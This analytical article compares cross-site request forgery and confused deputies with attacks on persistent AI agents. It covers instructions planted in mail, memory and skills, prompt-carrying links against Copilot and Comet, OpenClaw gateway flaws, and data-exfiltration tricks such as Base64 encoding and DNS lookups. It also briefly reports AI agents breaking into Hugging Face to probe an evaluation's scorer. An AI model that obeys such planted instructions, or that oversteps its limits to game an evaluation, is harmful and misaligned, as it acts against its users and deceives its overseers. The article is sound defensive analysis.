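# Request forgery against persistent AI agents with memory, schedules and connectors

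## Request forgery, confused deputies and persistent agents

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), another site or a link makes a signed-in user's browser send a state-changing request that the user did not intend. The request arrives with the user's credentials, so the target site carries it out. Similar forgeries threaten persistent agents, which are AI systems that act through tools for a user and keep state, such as memories, files or schedules, between sessions. Unlike a forged bank request, which moves money once, a forged instruction can end up in an agent's memory or schedule, and the agent may act on it again weeks later in the user's name.

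### A forged bank transfer

Suppose a bank's customers send money through a web form with two fields, the recipient's account and the amount. When a customer signs in, the bank's server sets a session cookie, a random identifier that the browser stores and sends with each later request to the bank. While still signed in, the customer visits a site that an attacker runs. The attacker's page contains an invisible form addressed to the bank, already filled in with the attacker's account and an amount, and a script submits it as soon as the page loads. The browser attaches the bank's cookie because the request goes to the bank. The session is valid and both fields are well formed, so the server transfers the money, even though the attacker never had the password or saw the cookie.

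Three conditions make this possible. The browser attaches the user's authority automatically, whichever page started the request. The attacker can predict all the parameters, which is easy when the form asks only for an account number and a sum. Finally, the request changes something at the bank. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading another site's pages, so the attacker cannot see the bank's reply and would gain nothing from a forged request to display a balance.

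Cookies are the most common form of automatic authority, but *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) also lists client certificates, the user's network address and a position behind a company firewall. The attacker it describes needed a domain name, a certificate and a web server, which together cost about $10.

A single forged request can create a rule that keeps working after the request ends. Barth and colleagues recount how an attacker used a CSRF flaw in Gmail in late 2007 to install a mail filter in David Airey's account. The filter forwarded all his mail to the attacker, who then took over his web domain because the domain registrar relied on email to authenticate its customers. A footnote adds that Airey later repudiated the incident, so the story is weak historical evidence, but it still illustrates how such an attack could work.

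Barth and colleagues also introduced a variant, login CSRF, that needs none of the victim's authority. The attacker's page submits the attacker's username and password to a genuine site, which signs the victim's browser in to the attacker's account. In their PayPal example, a dishonest merchant does this during a purchase. The customer then enters a credit card number, and PayPal adds the card to the merchant's account.

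### What the standard defences check

The most popular defence in 2008 was a secret token, and it is still a standard one. The bank puts a hard-to-guess value into its own transfer form, and the server rejects any transfer that arrives without it. The attacker's page cannot read the bank's form, so it cannot copy the value. The server must also tie the token to one session, or an attacker could put a valid token from their own account in the forged request. In one design the token is HMAC(*k*, *s*), a keyed hash of the session identifier *s* using a key *k* that only the bank's servers hold. The server checks a token by recomputing it, so it doesn't need to store a table of tokens, and nobody who sees the token can work back to *s*.

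Developers make simple mistakes with CSRF tokens. Some append the token to every link on a page, including links to other sites, which leaks it to those sites. Others forget to protect the login form, where no session exists yet to tie a token to.

A server can also check where a request started. Browsers often send a Referer header containing the address of the page that triggered the request, and the server can refuse requests from pages on other sites. It must then also refuse requests with no Referer, because an attacker can suppress the header. To find out how many legitimate users this would block, Barth and colleagues bought 283,945 advertisement impressions in April 2008 and recorded what the browsers sent. The header was missing for roughly 3 to 11 per cent of users over unencrypted HTTP, but for only 0.05 to 0.22 per cent over HTTPS. They attributed the gap to network equipment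 that strips the header for privacy, and proposed replacing it with the Origin header, which carries only the scheme, host and port of the initiating page's address. A site can also require a custom header on every state-changing request, since browsers let a page's scripts add such headers freely only to requests to the page's own site.

SameSite cookies move the check into the browser. When a site sets the SameSite attribute on a cookie, the browser withholds that cookie from requests that other sites initiate, so those requests no longer carry the user's authority automatically. Under the common "Lax" setting, the browser still sends the cookie when a user follows an ordinary link to the site. *Cookie Crumbles* (Squarcina, Adão and colleagues, 2023) questions the effectiveness of both SameSite cookies, which web developers had come to regard as the solution to CSRF, and token-based protections.

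Another defense is to make the user log in again. Before a large transfer, the bank asks for the password again or for a code from the customer's phone. The request then requires a new action by someone who has the password or code, which a page from another site cannot supply. Because this interrupts the user, sites tend to reserve it for a few sensitive actions.

Sites use tokens, Origin checks and SameSite cookies to determine whether a request started on one of their own pages. If it did, they assume that the customer wanted the transfer. That assumption is usually sound when a person fills in the form by hand.

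### Forgery from the genuine page

It breaks down in client-side CSRF, where the forged request comes from the genuine site's own script. The attacker prepares a link to the real site, and a script on the page builds a request from part of that link. Khodayari and Pellegrino describe an example in *JAW*, based on a flaw they found in SuiteCRM, a customer-management application. When an invoice page loaded, its script sent a request to whatever destination followed the "#" in the page's address. The script also added the site's anti-forgery token, as a well-built page should. An attacker could therefore choose the destination by writing the part after the "#". When the victim clicked the link, the browser sent the request with the right cookie, the right origin and a valid token.

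SameSite cookies do not help much here either, because the request starts on the site's own page. The earliest known case affected Facebook in 2018.

Khodayari and Pellegrino built a tool that traces attacker-controllable inputs through a page's scripts, and ran it on all 106 web applications in the Bitnami catalogue of ready-packaged software. It flagged 12,701 forgeable requests in 87 of them. They built working exploits for 203 requests, in seven applications. An attacker could influence the other flagged requests too, but nobody has demonstrated harm from most of them. A later survey of live websites, *The Great Request Robbery* (2024), found related request-hijacking flaws on 9.6 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites and demonstrated 67 exploits across 49 sites. The problem is common, but both studies demonstrated far fewer attacks than they found flaws.

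### The confused deputy

Computer scientists use the general term "confused deputy" for a program that fails in this way. The program holds one party's authority and uses it on a target chosen by another party, without checking that the authority was meant for that target. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which predates the web, described an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

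Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write any file in that directory so that it could record statistics about its own use there. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

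Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, since users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot carry a list of forbidden files, because the list would need changing whenever somebody added a file to SYSX. The problem, he writes, is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It had permission to write in SYSX so that it could record statistics, and it used that permission to write to a file the user had named. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

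Hardy's preferred answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user passes the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and can only pass one that they hold. A user with no right to write to BILL therefore cannot pass a capability for that file. The compiler has a separate capability for the statistics file and uses that capability only to write there.

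The forged transfer works the same way. The browser holds the customer's authority in the cookie, and the attacker's page sets the recipient. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) extends the comparison to AI agents that operate a web browser. The signed-in session supplies the authority, and whatever page the agent is reading supplies the target. Such an agent opens and submits the site's genuine form, including its token, so a defence that ties a request to the form cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

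### How text becomes an instruction

Plain text can be enough to steer an AI agent, whereas a web attacker needs a form or a script to steer a browser. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives everything as one body of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's message, earlier conversation, and the web pages or emails that the agent has just fetched. Nothing in that text reliably separates material to work on from instructions to follow. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email and one message asks the reader to forward an invoice, the model may treat that request as part of the task. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text in outside data for the agent to find.

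Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a closely related web flaw that lets an attacker run a script inside another site's page. In reflected XSS, the script arrives in a link and runs for the person who opens it. In stored XSS, the site saves the script, for instance in a comment, and serves it to later visitors.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* compares attacks on several browsers with built-in agents to cross-site scripting (XSS). In one test, the security firm planted false claims in a document and had the agent repeat them, which it likens to reflected XSS. In another, it sent a hostile Instagram direct message that took effect when the user asked for a summary of the page, which it likens to stored XSS. The firm does not name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders cannot tell which versions it tested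 or whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

In the Instagram test, the hostile text was stored on Instagram's servers. With a persistent agent, an attacker can also store it in the agent's own saved state. For such agents, stored prompt injection means an injection whose influence persists in that state and takes effect in a later session.

### The parts of a persistent agent

Two products show how these systems are built. OpenAI launched ChatGPT workspace agents for organisations on 22 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as shared assistants that run in the company's cloud and keep working when their users are away. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer or server. Its documentation describes an always-on program, the Gateway, that connects the assistant to chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram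 and Slack. The user chooses a language model from a commercial provider or one that runs locally.

The model reads the assembled text and decides on the next action, such as a search or an email. Almost everything else in the system determines what text the model gets and what its actions can reach.

**Memory.** OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, with daily notes in one set and curated long-term notes in a file called MEMORY.md. The files stay on disk until somebody deletes them. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent loads part of its saved state at the start of a task and may later edit that state on its own judgement, so one task can change what the next one starts from. Workspace agents keep a separate memory for each user inside ChatGPT. In Slack, however, colleagues in the same channel share the channel's memory,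 according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

**Connectors.** A connector is a stored link between an agent and an outside account, such as mail or file storage, that lets the agent read or act there as the user. It works roughly like a browser cookie, in that the authority is already in place when a request arrives. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two arrangements, in which either each person who runs the agent signs in with their own account or everyone uses a shared connection. Agents in Slack must use shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run while each user signs in. If the builder has connected a personal account, colleagues can then trigger actions in the builder's name, so OpenAI recommends a dedicated service account instead. OpenClaw stores its access tokens and keys in files on the machine that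 runs the Gateway.

**Scheduler.** A workspace agent can start on a schedule, when a Slack message arrives, or when another program calls it. OpenClaw has scheduled jobs that survive a restart, and a periodic check called the heartbeat, which usually runs every 30 minutes according to *Core concepts*, an unofficial guide to the software. The details vary between versions. Zhang and colleagues describe a file, HEARTBEAT.md, that holds the instructions for these checks, but *Core concepts* lists that file as retired.

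Timers and events start background runs, which begin without a user message and often with no user watching. The software supplies the opening prompt instead, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the turn looks like any other to the model. In an interactive run the user can read the replies, answer questions and object, but the user may hear nothing from a background run unless the agent finds something to report. Both kinds of run use the same memory and connectors.

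**Approval settings** determine which of an agent's actions need the user's confirmation. By default, workspace agents ask before every write action, meaning any action that sends, edits, posts or deletes. For some apps, the builder can change this to "Never ask" or set rules for particular actions. Builders can also add constraints, such as letting the agent send mail only to addresses at one company. OpenAI cautions that constraints limit what the agent can ask an app to do but don't filter what the app sends back, so a hostile email can still reach the model through a permitted search. OpenClaw has a similar option for commands on a connected Mac, where choosing "Always Allow" in a prompt adds that command to a list of permitted commands.

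Requiring approval conflicts with running on a schedule. If an agent runs at three in the morning and must ask before it sends anything, nobody will probably be there to answer, which gives its builder a practical reason to turn off the approval requirement.

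## What makes a delegated action forged

When an agent pays an invoice overnight, the payment service receives a valid token and logs a payment by the user. The log entry would look the same if a stranger had put the payment request in an email that the agent read. Since the credentials are genuine either way, a definition of forgery has to depend on who chose the action.

A forged delegated action meets three conditions:

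- An agent carries it out with the user's authority, for instance through a connector or a signed-in session.
- Its goal, or a decisive detail of it, came from someone whom the user gave no power to set it.
- The systems involved record it as the user's action.

Suppose Marta manages the office of a small architecture firm. Her agent has connectors to her mail, the firm's shared files and its payment service, and she lets it make payments under £2,000 without asking. One Monday she asks it to summarise the week's invoices. One is an email from a stranger, written like a supplier's reminder, requesting payment of £1,800 to a given account. The agent treats this as part of the job and pays. The stranger chose the goal and the payee, but the agent paid through Marta's connector, and the payment service logged the payment under her name.

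*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes almost the same sequence in a multi-agent system. The user authorises one agent only to summarise an inbox. That agent sends a finance agent a payment request without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credential. The service can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that text in an email caused the payment.

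An action can be forged even if the attacker supplies only one decisive detail. If Marta asks the agent to pay Harlow Joinery's invoice, and a stranger's email supplies false bank details for Harlow, the stranger decides where the money goes even though Marta requested the payment. A detail is decisive if changing it changes who gains, who loses or who gets access. The payee and the amount are decisive, while the payment reference usually isn't. *AIRGuard* (2026) makes the same point about email addresses, which can be valid and appear in a document the agent has read without belonging to an authorised recipient.

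No standard name covers all such cases, but several names cover some of them. The security firm Zenity uses "cross-site agent forgery" for a link that makes a signed-in user's account create an agent. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls stored prompt injection "cross-session stored prompt injection". *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) uses a broader term, "sleeper channel", which also covers planted files that another program later runs without the agent.

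A forged delegated action can begin without prompt injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an ordinary CSRF request that writes to an agent's memory, so no model has to read hostile text at that moment. The paper presents this as a constructed scenario, not a documented case.

### Thefts, mistakes and colleagues

If the stranger had copied Marta's payment token and used it from another computer, that would be credential theft. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists it separately from the confused deputy, where "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The two need different repairs because revoking the token stops credential theft, but if the stranger has planted an instruction in the memory of Marta's agent, the agent may follow it again as soon as she reconnects the account.

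The definition excludes Marta's own mistakes, such as typing a wrong digit. It also excludes ordinary invoice fraud. If a caller persuades her that Harlow has changed banks, and she tells the agent to pay the new account, the caller has deceived her, but she named the account herself.

Maloyan and Namiot describe a closer case. An attacker emails a tip about a daily health check, a routine test that a system is working, and includes a web address for the results. OpenClaw saves a note about it in memory. Days later the owner asks for "that daily healthcheck we got the email about", and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address. The software treats the job as the owner's. The owner wanted a health check but never chose the address, so the job is forged. Maloyan and Namiot traced the steps through OpenClaw's source code and left measuring success rates to later work.

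A colleague can also be authorised to instruct an agent. Marta has told her agent to log invoices when Theo, the bookkeeper, asks, so Theo's requests are authorised, but only for logging invoices.

Agents often miss that limit. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports tests in 100 invented office scenarios. In each, a colleague's email asked the agent to do one permitted internal task and to send an outside contact a message that the agent's principal had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the principal added that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. "Forged" is a strong word for an honest colleague's overreach, but anyone who broke into Theo's mailbox could exploit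 the same failure.

Agents sometimes exceed their task without outside instruction, and such actions are not forged. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking agent that is meant to order ingredients but also adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. The paper calls this task drift because no outside source commanded the purchase. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was not forgery either. OpenAI's agents attacked it during a security evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to the evaluation organisation METR.

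### From one payment to a standing rule

In a classic CSRF attack on Marta, a hostile page would submit a payment form with a fixed payee and amount. This works only if the attacker can predict every parameter, according to MDN's reference page for web developers, *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*.

An attacker acting through the agent can supply a goal instead of parameters. For example, an email asks the reader to settle the overdue balance, and the agent looks up the balance, opens the payment page and fills in the fields. The attacker doesn't have to predict the parameters, and the agent submits any secret token with the rest of the form. An agent may also try again where a form would fail. In Hossen's experiments, agents often resubmitted a request that the service had rejected.

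In the next version, the stranger's email looks like a notice about supplier records, and it leads the agent to save a note in memory that Harlow's invoices now go to a new account. When Marta asks the agent to pay all approved invoices at the end of the month, Harlow's money goes to the stranger, and the same happens the next month. Classic CSRF usually does its damage when the server handles the request, although a single request could also have lasting effects, as the forged mail filter in the Gmail story did. With an agent, the saved text can affect decisions that the attacker did not foresee. Both the memory entry and each payment whose payee it determines are forged.

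*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes a similar sequence using skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. The attacker altered a skill for summarising customer records so that the agent's summary included a supposed requirement to upload an extra copy. In a later session, the user asked the agent to submit that summary to the company's support portal. A second skill under the attacker's control then guided the agent to send the extra copy elsewhere, although the user had authorised only the submission to the portal.

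Once Marta schedules the month-end payments, the agent can pay the stranger without a new request from her, even while she is on holiday. Classic CSRF works only if the victim's browser is signed in and loads the attacker's page at the moment of the attack. Maloyan and Namiot list three possible triggers for a sleeper channel, none of which requires the attacker to be present: a harmless request from the owner, the agent's own running loop, or an outside event such as a timer.

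The stranger's emailed note could also affect services other than the payment service, for example by directing the agent to copy contracts from the shared files. A forged browser request, by contrast, generally carries one site's cookie to that site, which can protect itself by checking the request. Marta's payment service could have flawless CSRF protection and still accept the payment, because the payment comes through a connector she set up and the instruction behind it entered through her mail.

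Finally, the attacker can get answers. In classic CSRF the reply stays hidden from the attacker, according to *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, an archived guide from the web-security foundation OWASP. But Marta's agent can send email, so a planted rule could make it send each month's bank statement to the stranger and treat the stranger's replies as new tasks. Zenity demonstrated this kind of two-way channel in AgentForger, its attack on ChatGPT workspace agents, which OpenAI fixed in June 2026. By this point the stranger's standing rule can make the agent pay, copy and report for as long as the rule stays in place, and every action still appears under Marta's name.

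### Hidden requests and true facts

A supplier's web page might have a button marked "Summarise this contract". Marta clicks it willingly, and it opens her agent with a request already filled in and submitted. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the supplier as pre-approved. Companies have published promotional links that work roughly this way.

Her click authorises the summary, but she never asked for the memory entry, so only the entry is forged. Hossen points to a web precedent in clickjacking, where a third party disguises a genuine page so that the user clicks a button they did not mean to press. It is less clear whether the entry is forged if the agent shows Marta the whole request and waits for her to send it. If she reads the extra line and sends the request anyway, she has adopted the line. If the line is at the bottom of a long text that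 she skims, she has had a chance to object but has hardly made a choice, and reasonable people could disagree.

Facts are harder to classify, because an agent is supposed to act on what it reads. Suppose Marta tells her agent to reorder paper from the cheapest supplier that holds an environmental certificate. A rival emails, truthfully, that the current supplier has lost its certificate, and the agent switches to the rival. The order is not forged, even though the rival supplied the decisive fact and profits from it. Marta chose the test, and under that test a lost certificate matters no matter who reports it.

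Now suppose the rival sends its real account number and asks the agent to transfer next month's paper budget there. The number is accurate, but that does not make the rival a payee. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes whether a piece of content is true from whether it may influence a privileged action, and is concerned with the second question.

When a request makes a claim about authority, the truth of that claim determines whether the request is forged. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The request is genuine if the head did approve it and forged if not, even though the email can be identical in both cases.

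If the agent cannot check the claim and pays with probability *p*, it pays on a false claim with probability *p* and refuses a true one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to one, so no policy can bring both to zero. A signed approval, or a question to the department head, would let the agent tell true claims from false ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model repeatedly rewrite emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it only to read and summarise. The rewritten emails got the assistant to send a message in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, against 0.67 per cent for the originals. The most common method was to fabricate an earlier message from the user, which the assistant then took as the user's instruction.

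### Does a vague instruction authorise whatever follows?

Marta might say, "Do whatever the month-end checklist says." She has handed over the choice of tasks, so one could argue that she has authorised everything on the list. On this view, if an entry tells the agent to send money to a stranger, she delegated carelessly, and the payment seems forged only in hindsight.

I think this objection has some force, because people use agents partly to avoid spelling things out.

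A user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to follow instructions written by a stranger, such as what temperature to set the oven to. Siu and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition of a secure action. Let *H* be 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. Under their rule, an instruction from an unauthenticated source is acceptable as long as *H* = 1.

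One of the paper's examples shows the problem with that rule. A user asks the agent to order ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe website names the payment method to use. The paper calls this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But it also sets *H* = 1, since paying by some method serves the order, so its formula accepts the website's instruction. A separate condition on data flows would hardly help, because the agent must already be allowed to send the website's ingredient list to the same shop.

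The better reply to the objection is that a user who permits a kind of action has not thereby chosen its target. Hossen applies this to a task in which the user delegated setup work in general terms and a web page supplied the address that would receive the account's billing events. The user had allowed some kind of registration but had not chosen where the data would go. The same reasoning applies to the recipe, because the user gave its author a say over ingredients and temperatures but not over the payment card.

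Whether a payment on Marta's checklist is forged depends on who is authorized to add to the list. If the firm's finance director keeps the list and adds a payment to a new supplier, Marta's instruction covers it, because she meant to follow the director's list. If a supplier adds the same line through a stray editing link, the payment is forged even though Marta's words were the same, because she gave the supplier no power over the firm's payments.

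Agents tend to interpret loose instructions broadly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in which a user delegated a type of work without listing what was off limits, and a later request went beyond what the user had delegated. With no earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 per cent of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 36.2 per cent. After a history of legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0, 24.2 and 24.5 per cent. The models interpreted the same grant of authority differently depending on context.

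Hossen's policy requires the user to name the target, so a service would reject even a legitimate address that appeared only on the page. The user would then have to repeat the task with the address included. His experiments do not show how often this would happen, because every address listed in his test guides belonged to the attacker.

Users also sometimes delegate the choice of target on purpose. If Marta asks the agent to find a caterer for under £400 and book one, she wants it to pick the payee, and a caterer may win the booking with an attractive menu. But if hidden text on a caterer's website instructs agents to book it regardless of the alternatives, and the agent complies, the caterer has made the choice that Marta gave to her agent.

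## Links and web pages that command an agent

The supplier's "Summarise this contract" button can work because many AI assistants accept a prompt inside a web address. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, reads a parameter named "q" at the end of the address and copies its text into the chat box, so people can share a question as a link. An attacker can use the same feature to write a prompt for somebody else's assistant.

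### Filling the box and submitting it

If the page only fills in the prompt box, the user can read the prompt and must press Enter to send it, but if the page submits the prompt as it loads, the user only has to click the link. Similarly, a bank's transfer form could open with the attacker's account number already filled in, or a script could submit the form before the customer sees it.

*CoSnitch* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, describes how a link could make Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot, run a prompt without the user submitting it. The link's "q" parameter alone left the prompt waiting in the box, but adding an undocumented second parameter made Copilot run it at once. The researchers found that parameter's name in Copilot's explanation of why a link could not run a prompt by itself.

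A link that automatically submits its prompt to an assistant forges a request much as the hidden bank form does. The browser opens the assistant in the user's signed-in session, so the attacker needs no password. The attacker doesn't need a web page either, because the link can go straight to the assistant's real domain, where a user who checks the address before clicking will see the right company's name. The assistant's own page then sends the prompt, so the request would pass a check on where it started, as happened in the SuiteCRM flaw. If the page adds a secret token, the request would pass that check too.

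The forged parameter is free text, so the attacker can again supply a goal and leave the steps to the agent. An agent may even complete an attack with missing steps. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to exploit 44 known web vulnerabilities through agents. In one case, the agent supplied calls the attacker had left out. The attacker in these tests was the agent's own user, so the result does not show how often agents obey a forged prompt.

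### One click on a Copilot link

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an earlier attack on Copilot Personal that also began with one click on a Microsoft link. According to this report, the "q" parameter alone was enough to run the prompt. Varonis does not explain why its later report describes the parameter differently.

The prompt told Copilot to put a piece of personal data into a web address on the attacker's server and fetch that address. The server could then read the data from the request. Copilot had a safeguard against this, which removed a secret phrase the researchers were trying to send, but it covered only the first request. When the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice, the second fetch delivered the phrase.

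The attacker's server could also answer each fetch with a new instruction. In the demonstration, it requested the user's location, then what Copilot had learned about the user, then a summary of their last conversation. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first step. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab, and it needed no connectors.

Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but in June 2026 Varonis described SearchLeak, a similar attack that used the same parameter in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. According to the account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, one click could expose a victim's mailbox, calendar, and SharePoint and OneDrive files. Microsoft rated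 this second flaw critical and has fixed it.

The CoSnitch link could reach accounts the user had connected to Copilot Personal, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes the fix as server-side.

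Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack. The demonstrations in its reports on Reprompt and CoSnitch show that one click could be enough, but the reports give no success rates.

### CometJacking

The browser-security company LayerX found a similar problem in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. A link could carry a prompt and a parameter called "collection", which affected where the assistant looked for information. If Perplexity did not recognise the parameter's value, the assistant read the user's memory instead of searching the web, so an attacker could make it answer a prompt from the user's private data.

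That memory could include emails the assistant had helped to write and meetings it had scheduled. If the user had connected Gmail or Google Calendar, the prompt could also reach those accounts. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but it missed data that the assistant had first converted to Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

LayerX built one link that copied messages from a connected email account to its own server and another that took calendar invitations. LayerX also suggests that a link could make Comet send emails or search company drives, but reports no test of either.

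LayerX told Perplexity about the flaw on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That is hard to reconcile with a link that copies a user's mail. LayerX mentions no fix, but there may have been one later. Olejnik, a security researcher, says the underlying mistake is that the software treats the click as if the user had typed the instruction.

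### Reaching an agent on the user's own computer

OpenClaw's Gateway runs on the user's machine and by default listens only on the loopback interface, which other computers cannot reach. But the user's browser is on the same machine, and it runs scripts from any page the user visits, including an attacker's.

The same-origin policy doesn't close this gap because the Gateway communicates over WebSockets, two-way connections that browsers allow a page to open to another site. Unlike a classic CSRF attacker, the page can also read the replies. The browser uses the Origin header to report which site opened the connection, but the server has to decide whether to refuse it. The security firm ZeroPath explains in its account of an OpenClaw flaw that a page's script cannot change this header. A local server can therefore check it to distinguish its own control page from a stranger's, even though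 both connections come from the same computer.

In early 2026, researchers found several places where OpenClaw lacked this check or applied it too narrowly. GitHub's *GHSA-3FQR-4CG8-H96Q* (2026) describes a CSRF flaw in OpenClaw's browser-control service, which accepted state-changing requests from any website, so a hostile page could open tabs, stop the browser or change its cookies. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this by refusing requests whose headers show they came from another site. The separate Browser Relay extension confirmed that a connection came from the same machine but did not check which site had opened it. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23535*, this let a hostile page steal session cookies and run scripts in the user's other tabs if the extension was active.

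In another flaw, OpenClaw's control page accepted a Gateway address from a link, saved it, and immediately connected to it, sending the user's access token. A link naming the attacker's server therefore sent the token to the attacker. By itself, the stolen token was of little use against a Gateway that the attacker could not reach.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) shows how an attacker could get around that obstacle. A script on the attacker's page connected to the Gateway from inside the victim's browser and presented the stolen token. The Gateway did not check the Origin header. The token also carried authority over the approval settings, so the script could turn off confirmation prompts, move commands out of their protected container and then run any command on the computer.

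GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and lists version 2026.1.29 as the fix. The control page now requires the user's confirmation before it connects to a new Gateway address, even when a link supplies the address.

By late February the Gateway checked the Origin header, but only when a connection identified itself as the web dashboard or a chat widget. The developers had considered the check unnecessary for command-line tools and phone apps, which do not run in a browser. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, showed that a hostile page could identify itself as the command-line tool. The browser still sent the hostile site's address in the header, but the Gateway ignored it. Checking the header whenever one arrived, however the client identified itself, would have been safer.

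The page still needed the Gateway's password. The Gateway allowed ten attempts a minute but exempted connections from the same machine. Luz measured more than 300 guesses a second from a browser script, fast enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. That speed would not have been enough to guess the long random token that some owners used instead. After a correct guess, the Gateway registered the page as a trusted device without asking the owner, again because the connection was local.

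From there the page could send the agent messages and read its conversations. It also had access to functions for editing memory files, adding scheduled jobs and changing approval rules. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports that, in a demonstration, the firm guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent, but it does not report planting a scheduled job. OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report.

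According to Luz, Safari blocked these connections from secure web pages, while Chrome and Edge allowed them without a prompt. Firefox had begun to ask for permission, but by default only for users who had chosen its strict privacy setting.

OSV's *CVE-2026-41347* (2026) records another missing origin check in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31, although it affected only one proxy configuration and its severity was low.

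An Origin check can also allow too many sites. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome accepted messages from any subdomain of a trusted domain, and a flaw on one of those subdomains let websites send Claude prompts as if the user had typed them. BeyondMachines lists version 1.0.41 as the fix.

The check also doesn't help when the hostile script runs on the trusted site itself. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another browser extension with access to claude.ai could still start Claude tasks involving the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. Anthropic restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks in May, but the gap remained in version 1.0.80 of the Claude extension in July 2026. In that extension's default mode, the user must still approve a forged task before it runs.

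### Instructions carried from one site to another

With an agentic browser, an attacker may need only text on a web page, without a special link or a control port. When the user asks the agent to read the page, the text directs the agent to another site. The same-origin policy would stop a script on the page from reading the other site, but the agent can read both and carry information between them.

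In a test Trail of Bits published in January 2026, text in an outside document told the agent to open a service where the user was signed in, find the user's name there and put it into another web address. The browser automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's request. Trail of Bits calls this functionally identical to CSRF because instructions from one place use the session at another. This attack does more damage than CSRF because the attacker also learns what the signed-in page contains, as in cross-site scripting.

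Another test reproduced login CSRF. A hostile page included a sign-in link for the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link, which signed the user in to that account. The user might then enter private information there, as the PayPal customer did in the 2008 example.

Restricting which sites the agent can contact did not reliably stop leaks. The researchers had an agent request a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. The browser had to look up the name, so anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups could read the data. The researchers also leaked data through Google searches that combined it with rare terms, because a site owner can monitor such searches.

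In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) attacked four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, through ordinary page text that disguised instructions as helpful advice about the user's task. The attacks succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time across nine types of harm, including password leaks and posts in the user's name. The attacker only needed to post a comment or buy an advertisement on a page the agent would read. These rates are for 2025 agents and may not hold for current ones.

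Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The browser would keep a list of every site and file that had entered the chat:

- With nothing on the list, the agent could make requests freely.
- With one site, it could contact only that site.
- With two or more, it could make no requests, because nobody could tell which source had influenced its output.

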